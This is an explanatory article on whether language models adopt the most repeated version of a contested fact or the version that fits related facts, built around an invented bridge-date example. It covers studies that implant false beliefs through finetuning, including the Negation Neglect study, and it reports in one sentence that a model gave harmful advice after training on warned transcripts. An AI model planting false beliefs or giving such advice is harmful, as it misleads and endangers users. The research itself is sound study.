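# Claim Frequency and Consistency with Related Facts in What Language Models Learn to Believe

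## What it means for a language model to adopt one version of a fact

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and computer code. Training stores information from this text in the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall from its weights when the prompt doesn't supply the answer.

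Any corpus of that size contains contradictions. For example, two local histories may give different years for the same event, or an old encyclopaedia entry may stay online alongside its correction. A *version* is one of the incompatible answers to a single question in a corpus. There are three competing accounts of which version a model adopts. On the frequency account, the model adopts the version asserted most often in the corpus. On the consistency account, it adopts the version that best fits the other facts in the corpus. On the third account, the outcome depends on how reliable the source's kind of text has been elsewhere in the corpus. All three accounts have to start from the same training procedure, which itself gives a strong reason to favour the frequency account.

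### Next-token training

Software first splits text into tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary typically contains 30,000 to 250,000 tokens, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023). At each position in a text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

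The penalty for a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty over the corpus, which is called the cross-entropy loss. Because the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, a model receives a large penalty whenever a token it had nearly ruled out occurs.

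An invented example, which will serve throughout, shows what follows from this. Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus date the opening of a certain bridge. In 70 of them the year is 1941, and in the other 30 it is 1931. Further documents never date the opening, but according to them the ferry that the bridge replaced closed in 1931, and the bridge's designer died in 1935. Suppose too, for simplicity, that all 100 documents use the words "The bridge opened in" and that each year is a single token. If the model gives probability q to 1941 and 1 − q to 1931, its average loss on this prompt is

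L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this function is zero where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611, compared with 0.693 for a model that splits its probability evenly, 0.765 for one that puts 0.9 on 1941, and 1.389 for one that puts 0.99 on it. Near-certainty in the majority version therefore gives a higher loss than an even split. The loss is lowest when the model gives each version a probability equal to its share of the documents, which is called *frequency matching*.

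The result also holds when there are more than two answers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) derives it by splitting the loss into a constant that the model cannot change and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the text's probability distribution and the model's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the loss is lowest only when the model matches the text's distribution. For a finite corpus, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) writes each token's probability in that distribution as the number of times the prompt is followed by the token, divided by the number of times the prompt occurs.

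That calculation uses neither the truth about the bridge nor the facts about the ferry and the designer. If a network could fit every prompt separately and perfectly, related facts could not change its answer to a prompt in the corpus. They can matter only because real networks can't do this. A real network uses one set of weights for all prompts, and its training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Most questions that people type also never occurred word for word in the corpus, so there is no count to match. A source's record can affect the answer more directly, because "According to the county register, the bridge opened in" is a different prompt from the same sentence without the source and has its own frequencies.

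Izzo tested how closely the predictions of trained models match the ratio of counts in their training text. The test used Pythia, a family of openly available models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and a sample of prompts balanced by length and by how often they occur in that text. The match was almost perfect for 20% of the sample, and the best cases were mostly templates and computer code that allow only one continuation. Among prompts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the mismatch grew with the uncertainty of the next token in the corpus. The rank correlation was 0.81 in the 12-billion-parameter model, which may have trained poorly because its developers misconfigured its starting weights. This is a reason to treat 0.7 against 0.3 as a baseline rather than a forecast. However, the frequent prompts with the worst match had the equivalent of dozens or hundreds of equally likely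 continuations, while the bridge example has two.

When a prompt occurred only once or twice, the models usually gave its recorded continuation almost no probability, but they gave it a moderate probability when similar text elsewhere in the corpus made it predictable, as with numbered lists or error logs. So other parts of a corpus do influence predictions for rare prompts, at least for formatting. It is harder to tell whether facts about ferries influence predictions about bridges.

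### How 70% becomes 100%

The software that runs a language model chooses each token using the model's probabilities, and Chang and Bergen list the common ways of doing so. If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, a frequency-matching model that gives 1941 a probability of 0.7 outputs 1941 about 70 times in 100. If the software always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the output is 1941 every time. A setting called temperature gives results in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of 1941 to about 84%.

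A user who asks a hundred times and gets 1941 every time therefore cannot tell whether the model gives that year a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The answers agree because the decoding always picks the most probable year, and training may have only matched frequencies. The most probable year does not need a majority, since 40 documents for 1941 would outweigh 60 spread over a dozen other years. This effect, known as mass splitting, complicates many experiments.

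A model can also word one version in many ways. "1941", "It opened in 1941" and "In 1941, after long delays" all express the same version, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, estimated such sums by sampling many replies and grouping those with the same meaning. Base models, which have had only next-token training, were well calibrated on question-answering tasks: answers they gave about 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Models lost this calibration after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, and also when they reasoned step by step before answering. Probabilities from a finished chat model are thus a poorer guide to what the model learned from next-token training.

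Calibration, which compares a model's confidence with its rate of correct answers across many questions, is different from frequency matching, which compares the probability a model assigns to each version of one answer with the share of documents that state it. If the 70 documents are mistaken, a frequency-matching model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a false date, but it may still be well calibrated over a thousand other questions.

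### Three meanings of consistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work on consistency since 2019 and found no commonly agreed definition, only many narrow ones that sometimes contradict each other. In the bridge example, the 70 documents that give 1941 all agree. This agreement is *claim frequency*, the number of times the corpus asserts a version, including paraphrases. Without an agreed definition of consistency, someone might call 1941 the consistent version because of it.

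*Cross-corpus consistency* is how well a version fits the other facts, and 1931 fits them better. Ferries tend to close when the bridge that replaces them opens, and a 1941 opening would have come six years after the designer's death. Neither fact is decisive, because a ferry company can go bankrupt before the bridge opens, and a large bridge can open after its designer dies. Consistency is a matter of degree, and it depends on background knowledge about ferries and careers that the model would also have had to learn from the corpus.

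Separating the two measures takes care because a related fact supports or contradicts a version without restating it. For example, "The bridge celebrated its tenth anniversary in 1941" supports 1931, but a researcher who only counted words that occur together would count it as support for 1941.

Researchers also use "consistency" for a model's agreement with itself. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) call a model consistent if it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" with the same network. They distinguish this from correctness and note that models are not explicitly trained for it. *Self-consistency*, in this sense, is a property of the model and not of the corpus. A model that answered 1941 under every wording would be as self-consistent as one that always answered 1931.

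### Random and systematic errors

How well a false version of a fact fits with related claims depends on where the error came from. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A *random error* is a slip in the working that produces, say, 2x + 11. The problem gives no reason to expect 11 rather than 13 or 17, and the slip is unrelated to the one in the next problem. A *systematic error*, which Krestnikov calls coherent, comes from applying a false rule everywhere. One of his rules is a(b + c) = ab + c, which leaves the second term unmultiplied and gives 2x + 5. Anyone who has worked out the rule can predict the wrong answer to a new problem.

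For the bridge, random errors would be typing slips, such as 1914 in one document and 1947 in another. A systematic error might begin with a guidebook that mistook a reopening after repairs for the original opening. If later writers copy the year along with the ceremony, the band and the name of the mayor who cut the ribbon, the false version also has related facts that support it.

The two kinds of error therefore help distinguish the accounts. If only the count for each version matters, a false answer that appears 30 times should get the same probability whether it belongs to a wider story or stands alone. Under the consistency account, the answer should get a higher probability when it belongs to a story. An uncomfortable consequence is that related claims would support an elaborate error just as they support a well-documented truth.

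### Signs of adoption

Saying that a model has adopted 1941 is shorthand for a pattern in its output, which can be weak or strong. Four signs of this pattern follow, from weakest to strongest.

1. The version has a higher probability than it had before training. This is weak because rival versions can pass together: a frequency-matching model has learned 1931 too, and gives it 0.3.
2. The version is the model's top answer. Only one version can pass for a given prompt, but a narrow lead is enough, and the result may hold for that prompt alone.
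3. The version remains the top answer when the wording changes, for instance from "When did the bridge open?" to "In what year did traffic first cross?" *Hallucination-R1*, discussed below, shows why a single phrasing is not enough.
4. The model uses the version in further inferences. Asked how old the bridge was in 1961, it answers twenty. Asked whether the designer lived to see the opening, it answers no.

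The rewording test is useful because a correct top answer to one wording of a question is weak evidence that the model's answer is stable. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases in which a model answers the original question correctly but gets a paraphrase with the same meaning wrong.

Tests of inference are the hardest for a model to pass by only repeating a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models and built a set of tests around inference. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the normal temperature is 350 °F). Besides asking about baking directly, they had the model write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also checked whether the model maintained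 the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

A model can show one strong sign of adoption without showing another. After training on documents that described gravity as an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. Adoption is better treated as a matter of degree, and a study that reports only the second sign has not shown the fourth.

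### Why ordinary text cannot settle the question

It is hard to decide between the accounts by checking which facts an existing model gets right, because true claims are usually both more frequent and more consistent with related facts. Writers who independently consult the same records arrive at the same year, so that year appears more often. The events also leave behind timetables, obituaries and council minutes that fit that year. An isolated error lacks both the repetition and the supporting documents.

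Studies of knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities joined by facts, show that entities with more connections also tend to be mentioned more often. In *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025) asked five models to judge statements from five such graphs as true or false. The models recognised a larger share of the facts about entities with more links. The researchers suggest that these entities probably also appear more often in training text, so the result is not clear support for the consistency account. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured part of this overlap. In their graph of 432,562 verified facts, entities that more facts pointed to also tended to have names that occurred more often in English Wikipedia and pages with more views.

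Both studies compare different entities, not rival versions of the same claim, so they establish the confound only indirectly. The confound is still serious enough that a high score on well-connected facts cannot support one account over the other. Distinguishing the accounts requires text in which frequency and fit favor different versions of a claim, and researchers usually have to write that text. In the bridge corpus, 1941 appears more often, but 1931 fits the related facts better. If models trained on many such corpora consistently gave the minority year a probability clearly above 0.3, frequency matching alone could not explain it.

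## The case that the most repeated version wins

The frequency account rests on the fact that the training loss has no term for truth. Related facts can affect the date a model learns for the bridge only indirectly, through weights used for both topics. Anyone who claims a large role for related facts therefore has to show that this influence is strong enough to compete with repetition.

The loss also fixes how hard each document pushes the model towards its own date. Let d be the difference between the raw scores that the network gives to 1941 and 1931, which it converts into the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A document that gives 1941 pushes d up in proportion to 1 − q, and a document that gives 1931 pushes d down in proportion to q. With 70% of the documents on one side and 30% on the other, the average push is proportional to

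0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q = 0.7 − q.

The average is positive when q is below 0.7 and negative when q is above it, so training moves q towards 0.7. At 0.7, each 1931 document pushes more than twice as hard as each 1941 document, which exactly offsets there being fewer 1931 documents.

If this picture is right, a model should recall a fact more reliably when more documents state it, and should lose the fact when those documents are removed from the training data. The probability the model assigns to the fact should also rise just after each encounter with it. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though mostly with facts that have only one version in the text.

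### Frequency and recall across a training run

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied when the link between frequency and recall appears during pretraining, the long first stage of next-token training. They followed OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published its training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They asked the model about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages, and counted an answer as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in the reply. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both its subject and its object. Any document that mentions both France and Paris therefore adds one to the count for Paris being the capital, whether or not it states that fact.

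At the last checkpoint, after 400,000 steps and about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The correlation was weak after 10,000 steps but had reached 0.95 after 30,000 steps, or about 125 billion tokens. Accuracy in English also rose early, reaching about 80% by step 50,000 and barely improving afterwards.

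The figure of 0.93 is limited evidence about individual facts. A model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall describes a group of facts with similar counts, and averaging over the group hides the differences among them. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict individual facts, using a rule that labels a fact as recalled if its count reaches a threshold. With the best threshold for each language, the rule's accuracy ranged from 60% in Spanish to 84% in Greek. In English, the threshold was 108 documents and the accuracy was 82%. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so labelling every fact as recalled would have been almost as accurate.

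Some of the rule's errors were facts that the model recalled despite low counts. There were 7 of these in English, 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. As evidence, they found that the model's internal activity for a prompt and for its English translation was more similar for these facts than for rare facts the model got wrong. However, many of the exceptions concern continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may be lucky guesses.

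If transfer explains the exceptions, they do little to weaken the frequency account, because the facts are frequent when counted across all languages. But if a statement in English can support an answer in Arabic, repetition can't mean only that the same words recur.

### Deleting documents and comparing counts

Rare facts might also be harder to learn for reasons unrelated to their rarity. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They matched trivia questions to training documents by the names in them. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. Models showed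 the same trend on a second set of questions, but human annotators, who had the relevant background text in front of them, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents.

The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many documents before the deletion. It changed little on questions that had few, which the first model also mostly got wrong. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

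So the deleted documents did cause much of the first model's success, but it is less clear that repetition of the claim was the reason. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes the sentences that give his birthplace, along with accounts of his family, his political career and his exile from the city, all of which fit a Florentine birth. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of documents for 300 questions, and 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained relevant information that did not settle it, and much of this may well have been related facts in the sense used here. The count that predicted accuracy so well therefore included both repetitions of the claim and supporting material.

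Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the effects of different kinds of repetition without retraining any models. They studied 32 masked language models, an older type that fills in blanks in sentences. In their main comparison, they estimated how much more likely a model is to fill the blank with a name if that name occurs most often with the subject in the training text, rather than second most often. For BERT-base, a widely used masked model, the difference was 18.5 percentage points. Being the name that occurs most often with the wording of the prompt, whatever the subject, added 12.4 points. If the exact sentence appeared in the training text, that added only 3.0 points.

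These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the predictions, which the researchers acknowledge they can't test. The exact-match requirement was also strict, since a single extra comma broke a match. Even so, the ranking fits poorly with a simple version of the frequency account. The exact sentence is the purest case of a repeated claim, but it had the smallest effect. The largest effect came from two names appearing in the same sentence for any reason. In the corpus, the web browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple, which makes it, and in 256 with Google. Presumably very few of those 256 claim that Google makes Safari.

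The researchers included prompts whose correct answer was not the word that usually appears with the subject. In one example, BERT completes "Paris is not the capital of" with France. A model that works this way has learned an association between two names, and that association would be just as strong if half the sentences that produced it were denials.

### What a single encounter adds

A finished model shows only the combined effect of many encounters with a fact. To measure the effect of each encounter, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added 120 passages to the training text of OLMo. The passages described things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so they could not have been in the earlier training data. The researchers continued the original pretraining from saved checkpoints and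 inserted the passages into the batches, the groups of text that the model processes in a single step. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but in different words each time, and the last 40 appeared once.

At every step the researchers measured the probability of short target phrases in 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences were copied from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some could be completed only by combining information from several sentences of a passage. For all three kinds, the probability jumped soon after each encounter with the passage, then fell until the next one. The jumps were largest for copied sentences and smallest for those that required combining information. The first jump was the biggest, and later ones were about the same size as each other. The formula above predicts roughly equal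 jumps for an unlikely answer, because 1 − q stays close to 1 while q is small.

The losses between encounters followed a regular curve. If R is the fraction of the original gain that remains, then between times t₁ and t₂ after the last peak

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

For copied sentences from identical passages, the model at the 500-billion-token checkpoint lost a quarter of the original gain (a = 0.25) with each tenfold increase in the time since the peak. For example, it lost a quarter between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and another quarter by 1,000 steps.

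Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on every kind of test sentence, but the model usually forgot them faster. At the same checkpoint, the forgetting constant on copied sentences was 0.25 for duplicates and 0.21 for paraphrases. On combination sentences, it was 0.20 for duplicates and 0.15 for paraphrases. By the end of the measurements, the two groups had reached a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest that the faster forgetting of duplicates helps explain why removing duplicate text from a corpus produces better models.

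The difference in forgetting did not appear in every test. At the latest checkpoint, after 1.5 trillion tokens, the effects of duplicates and paraphrases faded equally fast on reworded sentences, and the effects of duplicates faded more slowly on combination sentences. In a smaller OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, the effects of paraphrases faded slightly faster on both copied and reworded sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint. It is safer to conclude that ten copies and ten paraphrases have effects of about the same size after a while.

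That similarity matters when versions of a claim conflict. A historian who found that 69 of the 70 documents for 1941 were copied from the first would treat all 70 as one source. Nothing in these results suggests that training discounts copies in this way. Developers can remove exact copies before training, but if dozens of writers take a date from one guidebook and state it in their own words, the filter will leave in each version as a separate claim.

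Because models forget, the gap between encounters with a fact matters as well as their number. Chang and colleagues propose a *learnability threshold*, an interval beyond which each gain disappears before the next encounter, so the gains never accumulate however long training lasts. For reworded sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the line fitted to the remaining gain reaches zero after roughly 90 billion tokens. This figure is a long extrapolation, since the researchers only tracked forgetting over about 6 billion tokens. It also depends on the training set-up, and fell to a few billion with batches one-sixteenth the size.

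Such a threshold could turn a modest majority into a decisive one. Suppose that 50 documents date a bridge, 35 to 1941 and 15 to 1931, spread evenly through a corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens. The 1941 date would appear about every 49 billion tokens and the 1931 date about every 113 billion. If the threshold were 90 billion tokens, the gains for 1941 would build up while those for 1931 faded to nothing between appearances, and 1941 would end with much more than 70% of the probability. No one has tested this prediction in that form. Chang and colleagues gave each passage only one version and measured probabilities without checking which answers the model would write. They also expect the threshold to depend on how many similar or related facts the corpus contains and on whether its facts change over time.

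### Timing and the frequency of other facts

A model may also learn more from an encounter with a claim at some points in training than at others. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 44 million parameters by default, on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, and the wording varied between biographies. Because the researchers designed the attributes so that none could be inferred from the others, related facts cannot explain any effect of frequency in this experiment. This makes it a useful check on the studies of natural text.

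The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each value was overall, such as the share of the population that came from Shanghai. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level achievable from these shares alone, without any information about individuals. They began to connect particular people with particular attributes only after this plateau. Frequency therefore determined the models' predictions in the first two phases, but this was the frequency of each answer across all questions. A model at the same stage, asked about the bridge, would favour years that are common for bridges.

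The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the corpus. Zucchet and colleagues argue that during the plateau the network was forming the connections it needs to look up a fact from a name. These connections use attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in a text. When the researchers gave an untrained network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

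The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could build its lookup connections from the frequent names and then use them for everyone. But it then learned the rare people slowly. A schedule that showed the model a small group first and then everybody equally often gave better results. The number of documents about one person therefore affected how soon the model could learn about another person who had nothing in common with the first.

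Order also mattered after the initial training. When the researchers finetuned a model on new people, continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of text, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new text reduced the damage but did not prevent it. If these results carry over to large models, a version's total count in the corpus only approximates its influence. A document that appears late in training, after the model's lookup connections have formed and when little training remains to cause forgetting, should have more influence than one that appears at the start.

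### Documents that deny what they repeat

So far, a repetition has meant a document that states a claim, or at least contains the right pair of names. But many real documents, such as fact-checks, retraction notices and histories of hoaxes, mention a claim only to reject it. A sensible definition would count these against the claim, or at least not for it.

Early evidence suggested that documents labelled as false may still count in favour of the claim they repeat. Slocum and colleagues, whose implanted facts included the cake baked at 450 °F, also trained models on documents with a label identifying the text as false or synthetic. The labels weakened the implanted belief only when the fact was egregious, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Training no longer implanted the belief effectively when the researchers told the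 model to pretend that the information was true.

A 2026 study went much further and named the effect Negation Neglect. The researchers invented six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated varied documents that described it as true, then added several sentences to the start and end of every document stating that the content was false and that no one should believe it. They finetuned a separate copy of the large language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for each claim and asked it 50 questions in four formats, some of which tested whether the model would do more than repeat the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

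| Text about the claim | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| None (before finetuning) | 2.5% |
| Documents that state the claim | 92.4% |
| The same documents with denials at the start and end | 88.6% |
| Documents with denials and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents whose own sentences deny the claim | 0% and 7% (two claims) |
| Documents with denials, placed in the prompt without finetuning | 15.3% |

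The denials at the start and end reduced belief by less than four percentage points. Adding a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim gave a similar result. Documents that instead described the claim as fiction, or as having a 3% probability of being true, raised a smaller Qwen model's belief rate from 12% to above 97%. The researchers found the same effect in GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. In one model, the effect extended to behavior. After training on transcripts of harmful advice that came with a warning never to imitate them, the model gave harmful advice itself, although other models did not always do so.

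In the last row of the table, the model had the same documents in its prompt and rejected the claims most of the time. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models failed to understand the denials. The denials stopped working only when the model was trained on the documents.

Putting the denial inside the sentence did work. After training on documents with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the model almost never treated the claim as true. The 7% came from a claim about Brennan Holloway, an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. In open conversation, the trained model denied that he was a dentist, but it sometimes put "dentist" in a blank after his name. When the researchers repeated the training without counting the dental words in the loss, the rate fell to 1.6%. This small remaining effect looks like the association between names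 that Elazar and colleagues measured in BERT.

### Which count matters

Neither of the obvious ways of counting documents fits these results easily. Documents with denials at both ends raised belief in the claim almost as much as plain assertions did, when they should have lowered it if each document counts according to its overall message. "Sheeran won the 100m gold" and "Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" had opposite effects, but their effects should have been similar if each document counts whenever it contains both names, as in the studies by Liu and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues.

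Counting individual sentences fits better. A sentence supports a version if its own wording asserts it, even when the surrounding sentences reject it. In the bridge corpus, a web page that quotes the mistaken guidebook for three paragraphs and then rejects it would mostly support 1941, while a page with the sentence "The bridge did not open in 1941" would not. Claim frequency is therefore best measured sentence by sentence, but none of the large studies of natural text has done this.

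The researchers found that the next-token loss was not enough to explain Negation Neglect, even though it rewards correct prediction of a false sentence as much as of a true one. They tested something close to this explanation by training a model on documents with repeated denials of the claim that Vesuvius erupted in 2015 and, at the same time, on 150 questions with answers that denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model learned to deny the eruption in conversation, but it predicted new documents of the same kind as well as a model that had come to believe in the eruption, with a loss of 1.12 in both cases.

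When the researchers dropped the questions and continued training on the documents alone, belief in the eruption quickly returned. Two different sets of weights fitted the text equally well, and training moved towards the one that treated the claim as true. The researchers call this an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on one kind of solution when the training text allows several, and they leave its origin open. The outcome partly supports the frequency account, because the model came to believe a repeated claim despite explicit denials. But the account's main argument was that the loss alone pushes a model towards the most repeated version, and here the loss did not favour either set of weights.

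It is uncertain how far the effect extends to pretraining. The finetuning concentrated many documents on one claim, with no other text about it. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original network unchanged, although varying the number of added weights made little difference. Pretrained models correctly treat Harry Potter as fictional, but this is weak evidence that ordinary training handles such labels correctly, because the corpus also contains many sentences that directly describe him as a character in a series of books. Retracted scientific papers would be a better test, but the corpus may also contain the pre-retraction versions and news reports about the papers.

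### Counts without rivals

The evidence for an effect of frequency is strong, but most of these studies leave out any competing version of the claim. Kandpal and colleagues and Liu and colleagues scored each reply against one expected answer, so a wrong reply got the same score whether the model had learned nothing about the question or had adopted a false version that was more common in the corpus.

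This also leaves two forms of the frequency account mixed together. In the first, which concerns absolute count, a model becomes more likely to know a fact at all as it encounters the fact more often. In the second, which concerns share, a model that has encountered two versions many times gives more probability to the one with more documents. A corpus with 700 documents for 1941 and 300 for 1931 has the same shares as one with 70 and 30, but ten times as many encounters with each year. The recall studies support the first form, but only the second predicts which of two well-known versions a model will prefer. Izzo's comparison of predictions with counts is more relevant to the second form than any correlation with recall, and it found a close match for only some prompts.

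Frequency is just as hard to separate from connections to other facts in natural text, and changing the corpus doesn't help. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts for their trivia questions across five corpora assembled by different teams and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is common in one corpus tends to be common in the others, presumably with much the same supporting material. Even the invented passages about Mars have this problem to some extent, because each was a long, coherent description, and every repetition of a claim also repeated its context.

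The facts in the biographies used by Zucchet and colleagues had no connections to one another, yet frequency clearly mattered. Repetition can therefore have an effect without support from related facts. It remains open whether a frequent answer would win against related facts that contradict it, because the biographies contained no such facts.

The closest test of two competing versions used documents that denied a false claim and also gave the true version, such as the name of the real winner of the 100 metres. Adding the true version lowered the average belief rate from nearly 90% to about 40%, and belief stayed highest for the more plausible claims. One of the researchers also informally recalled an unpublished trial in which half the documents asserted a claim and half denied it within the sentence. Belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. Equal numbers of documents did not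 produce equal belief, but the model started with a great deal of knowledge that counted against the claims. A cleaner test would begin with a model that has no knowledge of the question, give it both versions in fixed proportions, and change only how well each one fits the rest of the text.

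## The case that the version fitting other facts wins

There are two main explanations of how fit with other facts could affect which version a model adopts. The compression argument is that a version takes less space to store if it follows from what the network already stores. The co-occurrence argument is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a network predicts text better if it tracks whether a passage has been accurate so far.

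### Code length and the cost of errors

Software can use a model's predictions to compress text. It gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, and a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 takes 5. This code length is the training penalty measured with base-2 logarithms, so any change that lowers a model's loss on its corpus also makes the compressed corpus shorter.

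Krestnikov, who trained models on true and false mathematics, makes an argument that starts from this equivalence:

1. Training shortens the code for the corpus.
2. The correct answers to many problems follow from a few rules, so a code that contains the rules doesn't have to list the answers.
3. Random errors follow no rule, so the code has to specify each one separately.
4. Random errors therefore take more bits than correct answers.
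5. A learner that shortens its code should therefore favour the correct answers.

Systematic errors are an exception to the third premise, because a false rule can be as short as a true one.

To make the argument precise, Krestnikov uses the minimum description length principle from statistics. By this principle, the best model of some data is the one with the smallest total of two lengths: the length of the model, L(M), and the length of the data encoded with the model's help, L(D|M). For a corpus with answers from a correct system of rules T₁ and an alternative T₂, the total is

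L(M) + L(D|M) = L(T₁) + L(T₂) + L({zᵢ}) + Σᵢ L(aᵢ | T(zᵢ)).

L(T₁) and L(T₂) are the lengths of the two theories. Each zᵢ indicates which theory produced answer i, and L({zᵢ}) is the length of the code for those assignments. The sum is the length of the code for the answers, given their sources.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 problems, each solved correctly in one document and incorrectly in another. Each problem has 16 possible errors, all equally likely. Assume that each theory takes 100 bits to describe, though the exact figure makes little difference. A language model predicts each document separately, so specifying whether the answer is right or wrong takes 1 bit per document. A random error takes another log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but an error from a single false rule takes no extra bits, because the rule determines it.

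| Part of the code | Random errors | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the correct answers | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Description of how errors arise | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Right or wrong, for 2,000 documents | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000 correct answers, given the rules | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1,000 wrong answers, given how errors arise | 4,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Total | 6,200 bits | 2,200 bits |

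With more false rules, errors can again take extra bits to encode. If each wrong answer comes from one of 16 short rules picked at random, specifying the rule takes 4 bits, as many as for a random error. But if the last digit of the problem determines the rule, those 4 bits aren't needed. The number of extra bits an error takes therefore depends on how well the problem predicts the error.

### Why a cheaper answer need not be more probable

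The first four steps are sound for an ideal learner, but the fifth doesn't follow. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and let it divide the rest equally among the 16 errors. Half the documents are correct, so the average cost of an answer in bits is

½(−log₂ q) + ½(−log₂(1 − q) + 4).

The 4 adds the same amount whatever the value of q, so frequency matching, at q = 0.5, gives the shortest code, just as it would with a single false rule. Favouring the truth by raising q to 0.9 would increase the average from 3 bits to about 3.74. Random errors take many bits to encode, but the corpus contains 1,000 of them, and a good code has to allow for them.

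Memorizing the errors doesn't change this result. A network that has memorized all 1,000 errors assigns a probability of 0.5 to each problem's correct answer and 0.5 to its recorded error. The 4,000 bits are then in the network's weights instead of in the encoded text.

Krestnikov notes that the formula describes an idealized learner and does not prove how real networks train. A real network might learn the rules early and run out of capacity or training time before storing the errors. Even then, it could lower its loss by leaving half the probability for wrong answers of some kind, so limited capacity alone does not explain a preference for the truth. The explanation would also need some other bias in how networks learn.

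The argument does hold for questions that are not in the corpus. On a new problem, the rules still produce the correct answer, but errors memorized from other problems don't help predict new errors. An ideal learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and about 0.03 to each of the 16 errors, so greedy decoding outputs the correct answer every time. It does so as long as more than one document in 17 is correct. A model could therefore answer reliably after training on text that is mostly wrong, if the wrong documents disagree with each other.

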